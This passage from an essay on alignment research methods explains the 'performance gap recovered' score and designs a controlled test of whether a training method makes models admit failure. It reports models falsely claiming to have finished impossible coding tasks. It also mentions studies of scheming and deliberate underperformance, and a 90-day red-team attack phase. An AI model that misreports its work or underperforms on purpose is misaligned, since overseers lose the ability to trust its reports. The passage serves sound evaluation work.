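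Such mistakes can go unnoticed in a common alignment research score, "performance gap recovered", which Leike lists among the measures that make progress visible. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 80%. Researchers then train the strong model only on the weak model's answers, and it answers 75% correctly. This recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between the first two results, so the performance gap recovered is also 75%. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for an AI that surpasses them.

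The arithmetic is easy to check, but researchers need the right answers to calculate the score, so they can use it only on questions somebody can already answer. They have to make a conceptual judgement about whether a method that scores 75% on those questions would work where nobody knows the answers. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-written research will contain many such hidden judgements, including which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. They also expect its errors to be harder to find than human ones, because developers train models to win people's approval. The errors that survive this training will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

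### A worked example

A team could combine several of the usable practices to test one modest claim, such as that a new training method makes models admit failure. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. Testing the method on such tasks would be a good first attempt because any claim to have completed one is false, and a false claim in a test does little harm.

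Before testing, the team publishes its prediction that the method will bring false reports below 5%. It freezes two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had the extra training. An outside group then writes 1,000 impossible tasks of kinds not used in training, and 1,000 similar tasks that are possible. Two people who don't know which version wrote each final message decide whether it claims success.

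The team also states which results would count against it.

| Result | What the team must conclude |
|---|---|
| The trained version makes more than 38 false reports in 1,000 impossible tasks | The test has not confirmed the prediction |
| The untrained version makes 50 or fewer | The test says little about the method, because the model hardly needed it |
| The trained version completes at least five percentage points fewer of the possible tasks | The model may be giving up more often instead of reporting more honestly |
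| Reviewers find 20 or more false reports in 200 real jobs that the trained version failed to finish | The test does not predict real use |
| An attacker gets false reports on at least 40 of 200 new impossible tasks | The method is broken |

The limit is 38 false reports rather than 50 so that a model with a true rate of 5% would pass by chance less than one time in 20. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time.

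The possible tasks serve as a control. Without them, a model that always admitted failure would get a perfect score. Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies of scheming lack proper controls, and they cite as a warning the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising. The real jobs are included in case the model recognises the test.

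After publishing the first results, the team invites anyone to attack the frozen model for 90 days. Attackers may write any task, but they may not tell the model to claim success. Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar concern about a well-known study of deliberate underperformance, whose researchers had trained or told the models to underperform. The results might therefore show only that models follow instructions.

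The organisers pay for a successful attack, and pay less for a failed one if the attacker records the attacks tried and the hours spent. If nobody breaks the method, these records show how many skilled people tried. Forecasters should write down their expectations beforehand, and they have reason to be pessimistic because *The Attacker Moves Second* broke the defences it tested.

When the developer releases its next model, the team applies the same method and repeats the test with new tasks. If false reports rise above the limit, the original result still holds for the original model, but the team can no longer recommend the method for models in general. If the method passes on five successive models, developers will have a short track record as some evidence against the worry that each new generation makes the old evidence worthless.
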